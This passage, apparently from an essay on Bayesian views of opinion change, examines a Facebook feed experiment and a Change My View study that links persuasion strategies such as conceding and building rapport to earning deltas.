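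This is strong evidence that people's current feeds do little to sustain their opinions from month to month, but weaker evidence about where those opinions came from. A Bayesian agent with a surplus of ten 60% signals for a view gives it a probability of 0.98. If a different feed had left out three of those signals, the probability would be 0.94, and few surveys could detect the difference. A change of feed might affect someone still forming an opinion much more, but Facebook users in an election year already knew a good deal about the candidates. The result would also be expected if people simply didn't update on political news, so it doesn't distinguish such people from well-informed Bayesians.

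In the simulations, like-minded friends do harm mostly when people are unsure or get nearly all their evidence from those friends. Participants in this study could still read newspapers, watch television and talk to their families. The experiment also changed only individual participants' feeds, so it couldn't measure the effect of changing a whole society's feeds at once.

### Persuasion in an online debate

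Freeborn and colleagues studied persuasion on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters who change their minds award a badge called a delta to the person who persuaded them. The data include 3,051 opening posts and about 293,000 comments. The researchers used one language model to sort the replies into ten kinds of strategy and another to predict from part of each discussion whether it would end in a delta. They then fitted a statistical model of how the strategies were related to success.

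| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and changing the subject | −0.48 |

Replies that used a strategy with a positive figure were more likely to earn a delta. The statistical model lets a strategy's effect vary with the language model's forecast, so the figures show the direction and rough importance of each effect, not how much each strategy multiplies the odds. The forecasts alone were poor. Even after adjustment, their squared error was about 0.24, slightly worse than a forecast based only on the overall success rate.

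Freeborn and colleagues suggest a Bayesian explanation in which concessions bring people's background beliefs closer together, so that they interpret later evidence more similarly. A simpler Bayesian explanation is that a concession is evidence about the speaker. Someone who passes on only favourable arguments never admits a weak point, so someone who does admit one is probably not hiding much, and their other arguments deserve more weight. But people may simply be more willing to give way to someone polite, which would produce the same data.

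Concessions may also have played no part in the success, since people may concede more when replying to a moderate opinion whose author is already wavering. The negative figure for logic and evidence may be misleading too, because, as Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge, the category may include replies that mention evidence without using it well. The forum's users are probably easier to persuade than most people, since they come to have their views challenged and its moderators enforce good manners.

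Posters award deltas only when they are persuaded, so the forum's data can't show how often argument makes posters surer of their original opinion and drives people further apart. An experiment could measure this by asking posters to state a probability before and after reading replies. Adding a concession to some of those replies at random would also test whether concessions persuade. If they work by showing that the writer isn't hiding evidence, they should help most when the reader suspects one-sidedness, and a polite remark that concedes nothing should help much less.
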